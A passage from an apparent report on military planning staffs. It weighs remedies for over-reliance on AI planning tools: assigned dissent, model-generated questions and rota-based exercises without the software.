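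Assigned dissent gives one officer the job of arguing against the recommendation, and it needs no second model. It is suited to catching faults in reasoning, such as the War College plan that ignored resources. It is less useful against bad data, because the dissenter usually reads the same file. She may also argue half-heartedly if everyone knows the commander has already decided. Denzel's practice of showing where each plan would fail would give her a more specific task than general criticism.

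Software can support dissent by generating questions. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer used an AI tool to generate questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the supporting fire if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. In a civilian experiment, *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who received questions from a model produced more varied ideas than people who received an answer first. Their ideas were also more varied after the conversation than before it. The advantage may depend on the task, since a model that offered suggestions also preserved variety in a second study.

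Of these remedies, only exercises without the system directly maintain the skill to work without it. The captains from Fort Polk advise brigades to assume that their connections will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools. Such exercises also let an army measure how much skill its staffs have lost. They do not prevent correlated errors when the network is working, so an army would need to combine them with separate first judgements or a second model. With modest effort, it could get both the practice and a separate judgement by having one headquarters in five, chosen by rota, plan without the software during each exercise, and comparing that plan with those of the other four.
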